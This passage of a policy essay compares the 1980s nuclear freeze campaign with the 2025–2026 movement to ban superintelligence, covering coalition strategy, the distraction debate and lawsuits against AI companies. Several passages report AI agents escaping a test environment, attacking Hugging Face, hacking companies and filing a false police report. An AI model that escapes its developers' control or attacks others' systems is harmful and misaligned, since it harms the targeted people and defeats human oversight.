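| Company liability | Digital-rights groups, if it includes age checks | Support accountability but leave the details for later |
| Workplace bargaining rights | Some conservatives | Praise workers' voice without changing labor law |
| Data center moratorium | Construction unions | Exempt every project that already has a permit |
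| Ban on superintelligence | Safety groups close to the AI companies, if it includes a pause now | Say that no existing system qualifies |

Opposing federal preemption is the safest choice for a coalition that includes everyone, but it only protects laws that states have already passed. Support for a ban on superintelligence depends most on the wording. For example, a construction union can oppose a future system while its members build data centers for current ones, but it could not accept the ban if it also capped computing power.

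### Forsberg's proposal and the campaign of 1982

Randall Forsberg started out in arms control as a typist at a research institute in Stockholm. There she learned that test ban talks had broken down in 1963 because the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviets would allow only three. According to *Calling to Halt*, a history of the freeze campaign, she wondered why they had not settled on five.

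In mid-1979 Forsberg urged American peace groups to unite behind two goals, a nuclear freeze and an end to military intervention abroad. By December she had dropped the second goal. Wittner explains in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that several of these groups already wanted a moratorium on American weapons alone. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if the moratorium also applied to the Soviet Union.

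Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The campaign planned to win over peace groups first, then major interest groups and the wider public, and to enter electoral politics last. Supporters in western Massachusetts were too impatient to wait and put a freeze on the ballot in November 1980, where it won in 59 of 62 towns. Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, notes that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities that Ronald Reagan carried.

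The campaign's first national conference, in March 1981, had to decide what to demand besides a freeze. Some activists considered a freeze worthwhile in itself. Others, including Forsberg, saw it as the first step against militarism, and some of them wanted the campaign to oppose American interventions in poorer countries too. The conference kept to the freeze, a choice that *Calling to Halt* describes as a "lowest common denominator strategy". The sociologist Robert Benford, who studied disputes between moderates and radicals in the disarmament movement, found that they argued about the cause of the danger, the remedy, and how to present both to the public. The single demand settled the campaign's official remedy, but activists could still disagree about the cause and the presentation.

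Forsberg wanted the movement to be "very middle class", and organizers put its headquarters in St. Louis rather than on the East Coast. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings endorsed a freeze. On June 12, between 750,000 and a million people rallied for disarmament in New York's Central Park, the country's largest political demonstration up to that time. That fall, freeze measures won in nine of the ten states that voted on them. By October 1983, the AFL-CIO, which had been hawkish for most of the Cold War, had endorsed the freeze.

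California's Proposition 12 shows what organizers gave up for this breadth. Harold Willens, a millionaire who financed much of the campaign there, got them to add a promise of verification and remove a call to spend the savings on social programs. Polls suggested that the spending clause might lose the measure nearly 10 percent of the vote. It passed by only 52 percent to 48, so Willens was probably right that the clause could have defeated it. But the measure only required the governor to write to the president about the result.

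### How politicians endorsed the freeze without stopping the weapons

The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 to 149. It was nonbinding and left the two governments to decide "when and how" to freeze. Within weeks, Congress approved money for the MX, a new missile that could carry ten warheads. The Republican Senate rejected a freeze resolution that fall.

The White House had been looking for ways to take over the freeze's appeal since the spring of 1982. Maar found a memo in which an aide, James Cicconi, argued that the administration could not co-opt much of the movement unless it adopted the "freeze language". Another aide advised against deriding people who supported a freeze, since their reasons might be moral. A coalition that agrees on one issue is also vulnerable to opponents who raise another. An unsigned memo from December 1982 recommended using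 abortion to divide Catholics, whose bishops opposed both abortion and the arms race.

In March 1983, while the House was debating the resolution, Reagan announced a plan to shoot down incoming missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars. The physicist Edward Teller had already recommended missile defense to him as a reply to the freeze. The plan let Reagan promise safety from nuclear war without stopping the production of any weapon.

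Attempts to discredit the freeze campaign through guilt by association worked less well. Reagan said that foreign agents had helped to instigate the campaign, but the FBI found that the Soviets did not control it. Wittner reports that support for a freeze averaged 72 percent across five polls in 1983, almost unchanged from 1982. In one poll, however, opinion roughly reversed if a freeze would leave the Soviet Union ahead.

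The campaign lost momentum anyway. News coverage fell sharply after 1983. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner that September, which made it harder to win support for an agreement with Moscow. The Democrats put a freeze in their 1984 platform, but their candidate, Walter Mondale, did not make arms control a central issue, and Reagan won easily. In 1987 the campaign merged with an older disarmament group.

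The sociologist David Meyer blames American political institutions for much of the freeze campaign's decline, because they offer protesters so many places to be heard, from town meetings to congressional hearings, that a movement can spend its energy on participation that changes little. Rochon and Meyer, in *Coalitions and Political Movements*, examine the campaign's influence on public opinion, legislation and treaties. The freeze had public support for at least two years but got no binding law, and historians still disagree about its influence on treaties.

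*Calling to Halt* argues instead that the campaign was easy to co-opt because it had no militant wing. If so, the lack of a radical flank hurt the moderates. But the wider antinuclear movement did have militants. Two days after the Central Park rally, police arrested more than 1,600 people for blockading the United Nations missions of countries with nuclear weapons. If the freeze needed radicals, it is hard to see why these didn't help. The House resolution's wording and the MX vote suggest a simpler explanation, that politicians had little reason to do more when they could satisfy voters with a nonbinding resolution.

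### Whether the freeze changed Reagan's policy

Officials took the campaign seriously. David Gergen, then the White House communications director, recalled a widespread view that it was "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Wittner takes the remark from Jeffrey Knopf's 1998 book on protest and arms control.

Wittner argues that the pressure changed policy too. In April 1982, soon after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that nobody could win a nuclear war. In the fall of 1983, as protests spread on both sides of the Atlantic, he told his secretary of state that he might visit the Soviet leader and propose abolishing nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, met Western disarmament campaigners and credited them with influencing his thinking.

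The change in Reagan's language is the best-supported part of this account, because White House memos show aides recommending it in response to the movement. It is less clear that the movement deserves credit for the treaties. Reagan and Gorbachev signed their agreement to eliminate medium-range missiles in December 1987, after the freeze campaign had merged into another organization. Some historians give more weight to Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons. Maar replies that Reagan usually left the details of nuclear policy to advisers who disliked arms control, so his private views cannot explain much without outside pressure.

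Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimated that protest raised the chance of Reagan's move toward arms control by 20 to 40 percentage points and the chance of the later treaties by 5 to 15. He spent only a few hours on each case, so the ranges are little more than educated guesses, but a lower estimate for the treaties seems right. A nonbinding campaign may have changed what Reagan was willing to say, which was useful once a willing negotiating partner appeared.

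### The Clamshell Alliance

People who agree on a demand can still disagree about how to pursue it. The Clamshell Alliance formed in 1976 to stop a nuclear power plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, and its members agreed on that goal. About 2,000 supporters occupied the construction site on April 30, 1977. Police arrested 1,414 and held many in National Guard armories for up to two weeks. The arrests and detentions made the group famous and inspired similar alliances around the country.

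The Clamshell made decisions by consensus among small units called affinity groups, so a few people could block a plan that almost everyone else supported. This protected minorities and built trust while the group was small. In 1978 the alliance was planning another occupation when the state offered to let it hold a legal rally on the site. Its leaders accepted before all the affinity groups had agreed, partly because they feared violence and the loss of local residents' support.

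As many as 20,000 people came to the rally, several times the number who had occupied the site the year before. But militants, many of them from Boston, accused the leaders of breaking the consensus rule. They also wanted to cut the fences around the site, which others considered a breach of nonviolence. A separate group tried to occupy Seabrook by force in October 1979, and police drove them back with tear gas and clubs. The utility abandoned one of its two planned reactors, mainly because of cost, and the other began commercial operation in 1990.

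The freeze campaign largely avoided this dispute because it asked supporters to sign petitions, vote and march. People occupying a site have to trust strangers not to start a fight with the police, which voters in a town meeting don't. The Clamshell had no way to restore that trust once members thought their leaders had broken the rules. PauseAI and Stop AI have already split over illegal protest, though both want to halt advanced AI. A shared statement may be the most such groups can manage together.

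### What the Statement on Superintelligence asks for

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls in one sentence for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement does not say who would enforce the prohibition, who would judge whether scientists agree, or how to measure public support.

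More than 700 people had signed the call to ban superintelligence by its launch on October 22, 2025, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 signatures.

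Signers did not all agree on what they were asking for. The launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the call was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the same announcement, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that experts want to ban superintelligence.

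Hardin also reports a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This is good evidence of support for the Statement's first condition. Tegmark's claim that 95 percent of Americans oppose a race to superintelligence is not good evidence of this, because he seems to have simply subtracted the 5 percent who supported unregulated development, and someone who wants regulation can also support a race.

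### Who declined to sign

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were not among the Statement's leading signers. All three had signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The 2023 statement did not call for any action by their companies, whereas a prohibition would apply to superintelligence, which several AI companies say they are trying to build.

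Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, objected in more detail, and Zvi Mowshowitz recounts the argument that followed in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball thought that enforcing the ban would require a global organization with dangerous powers, and that signers could ignore this because the Statement did not mention enforcement. He also said he would have stayed silent if the Statement had opposed superintelligence forever. He objected to "until proven safe" because he did not see how research could continue under that rule. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he had assumed the condition was there to make the demand more acceptable to people like Ball.

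Tegmark replied that people demanded an end to child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". The writer Scott Alexander likewise defended stating a goal first and working out the policy later. Ball answered that child labor laws are much easier to enforce. He is right, but his objection applies to particular ways of carrying out the ban, and the Statement does not commit its signers to any of them. Leaving the method open is also the Statement's main weakness, because legislators have to choose one.

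Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, thinks it would not affect ordinary AI development for now. He regrets welcoming the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. In his view, opponents spent years using that letter to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, including people who had never wanted a pause. If so, the letter hurt moderates through guilt by association, and the 2025 Statement's milder wording may have been a sensible response.

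### From the Statement to a bill

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that supplied the missing details. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would create a new federal agency and pause advanced AI development until the agency had written safety rules. People who violated the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

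The bill also sets a lower threshold. The Statement covers systems that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The bill would ban any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that can easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor might argue that some existing models already qualify, so a person could sign the Statement in good faith and still oppose the bill.

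At least one organization, the Alliance for Secure AI, has come close to doing that. It is among the groups behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which repeats the Statement's demand almost word for word. But when the bill appeared, the Alliance's chief executive praised the sponsors and called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some employees of AI companies did endorse the bill, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but Congress has not passed it.

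Foreign governments have supported measures short of a ban. Two days before the bill, a group of leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), its backers include 21 countries and the European Commission, and it seeks mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. The call is more specific than the Statement about what governments should do, but it does not seek a ban. In November, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) described a common responsibility for "building advanced artificial intelligence" that is safe and widely available, a goal that almost any government or company could support.

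It is hard to say how much of this the Statement caused. Coxon's resignation and a summer in which AI agents hacked real companies would have forced governments to respond even without it. The Statement has most clearly influenced the wording other campaigners use.

The Future of Life Institute no longer relies on the single demand. In *Statement*, the institute's response to that week's United Nations meetings, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls but asked every country for licensing, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. These demands are harder to endorse without acting on them, but they will probably get fewer signatures.

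In the same week, President Trump told the United Nations that he would call artificial intelligence "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. This made the campaign's single demand harder to explain, because the demand depends on that word and would be unclear if the government used it for every chatbot.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

Both campaigns drew authority from experts and former officials. George Kennan, an architect of American Cold War policy, and William Colby, a former CIA director, endorsed the freeze. Hinton and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed the Statement. Their support makes a demand harder to dismiss as naive, but the MX vote suggests that such endorsements do little to constrain how Congress votes.

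Rivalry with another power is a problem for both campaigns. Forsberg dealt with it by asking both superpowers to halt, and Sanders cites Reagan's talks with Gorbachev as a model for an agreement with China. But the superpowers had roughly equal arsenals in 1980, so a freeze would not obviously have favored either. Trump says the United States leads China in AI "by a lot". A halt now would preserve that lead, which might make Americans more willing to accept it than Beijing would be.

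Any agreement to ban superintelligence would need verification, as the freeze did. Satellites could count missile silos, and seismographs could detect large underground tests, though weapons production was harder to watch. Inspectors checking a superintelligence ban would have no stockpile to count. Developers can copy a model onto other computers, and nobody can be sure what a new model can do before testing it.

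Governments also bought all the nuclear weapons, so Congress could have stopped the MX missile by refusing to pay for it. Private companies develop the most advanced AI with their own money, so a legislature has to forbid the work to stop it. The companies can also use revenue from the product to lobby against a ban.

Many more people would feel a loss from a ban on superintelligence than from a nuclear freeze. A freeze would have saved taxpayers money without taking away anything they used, but people rely on AI at work and hope it will produce new medicines. The Statement tries to separate useful tools from superintelligence, but the same company may be building both in the same data center, and an ordinary product may improve until it becomes superintelligent.

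Inspectors would probably have to track advanced chips and the buildings that house them, because those are what they can count. If campaigners demanded limits on those, they would reopen the dispute with the construction unions.

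## Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Campaigners against superintelligence ask people to worry about a system that nobody has built yet. Many AI ethics groups think this worry draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Existential-risk groups reply that attention to one danger need not reduce attention to the other, and that even a small chance of human extinction deserves a lot of attention.

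### The 2023 pause letter and its critics

The dispute became bitter in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper that describes language models as programs that piece together word patterns without understanding them. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who all helped write the paper, criticized the letter. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" and said the letter promoted a view of AI that benefited the institute's supporters. Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

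Besides loss of control, the letter's text in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) raises the question of whether to "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones". But it treats this as a future choice, while the critics were concerned with racist and sexist systems already in use.

Since then, critics have built a fuller case:

1. The public, legislators and funders have limited attention, time and money.
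2. Talk of extinction uses up some of what would otherwise go to present harms.
3. It makes AI products sound more powerful than they are, which helps companies sell them and raise money.
4. It steers regulation toward rules the companies prefer, and away from rules that would cost them money now.

In June 2023, *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply to the editorial, defends taking the existential risk seriously. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords has said apocalyptic fears are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. It adds an objection from poorer countries that wealthy people worry about future suffering while ignoring suffering that already exists.

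The argument that warnings of extinction distract from present harms can be wrong at one step and right at another. Companies might profit from talk of extinction, for example, even if nobody worries any less about discrimination.

### What extinction headlines do to other worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best direct test of whether people become distracted. Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

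Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely each harm is within ten years, or how large its impact would be. In the third study, participants rated all three.

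The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed, with a dash where a study has no result.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
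|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | — | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | — | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | — | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After a correction for testing many hypotheses, only the rise of 0.18 is statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. The effect did not appear in the third study, which tested for it in a larger sample. Participants in that study also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

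*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far. People who rate each danger separately can worry more about all of them at once, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures limited time. The experiments added stories about extinction without taking other stories away, so they could not detect whether extinction crowds out other topics in the news or in a legislature. They also measured the effect of a few headlines, not of years of coverage. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

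Funding for ethics groups doesn't show much displacement either. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after months of warnings about extinction. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Nobody can know what they would have given without the warnings, but ethics groups were not losing their main funders.

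The summit Britain held in November 2023 provides better evidence of displacement. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers. The organizers said other national and international bodies were already working on bias and misinformation.

### Which dangers move people to act

Some people who fear extinction now think it is the wrong thing to campaign on. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write from inside the AI safety community and recommend starting with harms people already recognize. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

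Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, which were the most consistent. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, so messages about jobs may not produce the most political action.

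This method only ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. It also measures what people say would move them, not what does. Three messages cannot cover everything a campaigner might say about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low score partly to people's reluctance to think about death, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this for AI.

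The test also came before Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, which brought warnings of extinction to an enormous audience. The size of that audience weakens the idea that the public cannot engage with the subject, although reading a post takes much less effort than joining a campaign.

If the ranking still holds, warnings of extinction threaten ethics groups less by competing for public support than by competing for officials' time. Trippenbach and colleagues even favor putting present harms first, arguing that anger over chatbots and teenage suicide could produce mandatory testing, independent audits and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots. Ethics groups might also resent allies who use their cause to advance another.

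### Whether the companies benefit

Companies have an obvious reason to prefer talking about the distant danger because, as an essay in Undark points out, discussing a hypothetical threat takes far less sacrifice than dealing with immediate harms. Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that insiders who say their products could end humanity are claiming that their work deserves unprecedented investment. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed.

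Exaggeration can also do harm directly. Branko Marcetic argues in *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026) that overstating what AI can do has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready. People who don't know the technology well are then more likely to accept its mistakes.

The main problem with this view is that many of the people giving warnings have nothing to sell. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, names independent academics, whistleblowers, Britain's AI Security Institute and the governor of the Bank of England. Some of these examples are weaker evidence than they seem, since the governor was warning about banks, not extinction. But they are good evidence for Phillips's claim, which is only that AI could be far more dangerous than the skeptics admit.

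The claim that AI products are weak has also become harder to defend. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe AI as little more than elaborate autocomplete. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Bender and Hanna may still be right to doubt that AI will cause extinction, because breaking into a company is much easier than killing everyone.

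A warning can be both sincere and useful to the company that gives it. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and dozens of other companies warned of a "limited window" to prepare for cyberattacks by AI, and asked for more government investment and collaboration. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* complained that the same companies were fighting to weaken or block safeguards, but did not say the danger was invented. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reported that the industry had spent years fighting safeguards.

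### Laws against catastrophe and laws on present harms

California's record doesn't fit the claim that warnings of extinction displace other regulation. If they did, laws on catastrophic risk should have passed while laws on present harms failed. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the main bill on catastrophic risk, and signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills, including several on deepfakes. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which covers catastrophic risk, and within weeks he also signed a law requiring safeguards on companion chatbots.

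That fall he also vetoed a bill limiting the use of AI to discipline and fire workers. The veto is the best evidence from California that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. But he objected that the bill was too broad, and he signed other workplace AI bills in 2026.

Rules on present harms can stall for reasons unrelated to warnings of extinction. Illinois officials postponed a hearing in June 2026 on when employers must disclose their use of AI to workers. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, reports that the officials wanted more time to work with other agencies.

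President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered dangerous models as well as present harms such as bias, fraud, loss of privacy and lost jobs. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, so both camps lost their rules to the same opponent.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft bill gives ethics groups a stronger reason for concern because it offered federal audits in exchange for a freeze on state AI laws. But legislators proposed that exchange, and at least one safety group criticized the draft.

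Companies also probably do not prefer rules aimed at catastrophic risks in general. Several fought SB 1047, while Anthropic endorsed the less demanding SB 53. This is consistent with a preference for rules that cost less to follow, whatever danger they address.

A lawsuit over present harms can expand to cover advanced AI. In June 2026 the Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children addicted. In September the department asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models after that filing and will not resume until it has more safeguards. The Hugging Face attack may have influenced the decision as much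 as the lawsuit did.

### How the left's position shifted in 2026

In February, Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* accused the left of refusing to take AI seriously. By September the left was arguing about AI in public. *Jacobin*, an American socialist magazine, published Seymour's article on September 16 and Phillips's reply to its argument the next day. Phillips compares past panics to the boy who cried wolf, but points out that the story ends with a real wolf. The magazine had already run *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), in which Garrison Lovely treats job losses and security dangers as parts of one problem, the power of the AI industry.

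Some critics still reject warnings of extinction but have changed their minds about the political effect of those warnings. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, Merchant (2026) tells readers that AI will not kill them, and he still accuses the industry of "doom marketing". He thinks the real danger is the companies that use AI to watch people and replace workers, but that fear of extinction may help the movement against those companies. This is a large concession, because according to the distraction argument such fear should weaken that movement.

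Other writers no longer make the argument depend on extinction. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* says that AI risks many kinds of catastrophe whether or not it could end the species. A tech worker interviewed for a socialist magazine in Smith's *In the crosshairs of AI* agreed that AI was hyped but thought it wrong to dismiss the technology as a next-word predictor.

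### The Public Citizen lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and a fund connected to Irreplaceable. A year earlier, Public Citizen's AI work was mostly about fake videos, chatbots for children and health insurers' use of AI.

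They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice because it breaks some other law. Here the argument is that the companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
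- developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks;
- releasing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- releasing systems that hack other people's computers;
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with past incidents, alleging that agents broke into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs then use the threat of extinction to help justify a complete halt. They quote Sam Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. They also cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go very badly.

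Critics have long called such remarks advertising. The plaintiffs use them as evidence that the companies knew of the danger, so executives may now have a legal reason to say less about it.

Advocacy groups suing AI companies say the threat from advanced AI has forced them to take resources away from other planned work (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). This is weak evidence that concern about extinction is crowding out other causes, because the law they are suing under requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, and California's courts accept diverted staff time as a loss.

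Public Citizen has not fully adopted the existential-risk view. A letter to its supporters, which Sommer (2026) reposted, sets aside the executives' "most grandiose claims" and says the attacks so far are reason enough to act.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI the same month, under the same law, without relying on the risk of extinction. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the Hugging Face attack a foreseeable result of careless testing. A judge could order better safeguards on that basis without deciding whether AI might kill everyone. The nonprofits want the court to stop development altogether, which will be harder to win.

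### Money and staff from the AI companies

Ethics groups also distrust warnings of extinction because of who funds them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first major investment round in 2021. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky later went to work for Anthropic. More recently, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action.

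The same accusation now comes from people who want to stop superintelligence. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI.

No existential-risk group appears to have answered Williams directly. Their usual defense is that insiders can make the companies safer and know things that outsiders do not. Coxon and Evan Hubinger give this some support, since their jobs made their warnings hard to dismiss. Donors also do not always get the policies they want. The Future of Life Institute took money from Musk's foundation and later called for a ban that would apply to his AI company.

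These replies weaken the charge that companies dictate what the groups say. They do less to answer the charge of divided loyalty, because someone with friends at Anthropic or investments in it may judge the company too kindly without being told to. Groups that accept no company money and employ nobody with a financial stake in the companies can answer that second charge better.

Some critics would not accept even that. In *Entryism*, Guest (2026) warns academics that AI companies and their allies may infiltrate institutions by pretending to oppose AI, so claiming to be against it proves nothing. Guest looks at whether people are materially aligned with the companies and whether they listen to criticism, and accepts that many people use the industry's language by mistake. It is fair to check financial ties. But if opposition to AI can itself be a disguise, no statement by an existential-risk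 group could earn these critics' trust.

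## Left and right in one coalition

Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon disagree about immigration, abortion and Donald Trump, but both want to restrain AI companies. An alliance between their supporters can reach voters and legislators whom neither side could reach alone. It also requires people to work with opponents they have fought for years.

### Why opponents join forces and what it costs

Political opponents in Congress have a practical reason to cooperate besides a shared threat, because most contested bills need votes from 60 of the 100 senators and neither party usually has that many. A bill with sponsors from both parties is also harder to dismiss as a partisan attack.

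A campaign against pornography shows how working with the other side can damage a group's reputation among its usual allies. In 1984 the feminist legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon helped Indianapolis write an ordinance that let women sue over pornography as a form of sex discrimination. Its sponsor on the city council was a conservative Republican who had campaigned against the Equal Rights Amendment. The council passed the ordinance, but other feminists organized against it, and federal courts struck it down on free speech grounds. The sociologist Nancy Whittier found in *Frenemies* (2018) that the feminists and conservatives had cooperated much less than their critics assumed, but the feminists' reputation on the left still suffered.

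Political opponents who form a coalition also have to leave some issues out of their platform. AI ethics groups want rules against discriminatory software. But in his December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, Trump singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" as a rule that might force AI models to give false answers. A joint platform that stressed discrimination could therefore lose conservative supporters.

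### Bootleggers and Baptists

People can support the same rule without forming a coalition. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they got a day without legal competition. Politicians could accept help from the bootleggers and give the Baptists' reasons in public, and the two groups never had to meet.

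Yandle expected self-interested backers to pay more attention than other backers to the details of a rule. In 1977 environmentalists wanted Congress to reduce pollution from coal plants, and producers of high-sulfur coal in the East wanted to keep their customers. Congress in effect required scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, at new plants, even those that burned cleaner coal from the West. This gave plants less reason to switch to western coal.

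In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen cast people who fear AI as the Baptists and AI executives who want regulation as the bootleggers. He has since given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political network that wants light regulation, so he has a stake in the argument too.

Churches, parents and most existential-risk groups resemble the Baptists. Anthropic is the obvious candidate for a bootlegger, because it sells AI and helps fund the campaign for safeguards. But SB 53, the California law it endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, so the law raises Anthropic's own costs without keeping out small competitors. Anthropic could still gain an advantage over large rivals that have spent less on safety.

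Unions have financial interests too. Actors get paid when studios need their consent to copy them, and Teamsters keep jobs if every self-driving truck needs a human operator. Unions state these interests openly, whereas the bootleggers relied on others to make the case in public.

The campaign to override state AI laws also has both sincere and self-interested backers. Some people sincerely believe that 50 sets of rules would help China overtake the United States, and AI companies would save the cost of complying with them. Almost any rule, or the lack of one, makes money for someone, so the fact that some backers would profit doesn't show that the sincere ones are wrong.

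### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors, unions, child-safety groups and existential-risk groups. On the right, Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley also fought it.

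Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians from AI imitations, decided the outcome. She negotiated a five-year compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, but dropped it after conservatives and child-safety groups objected. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost.

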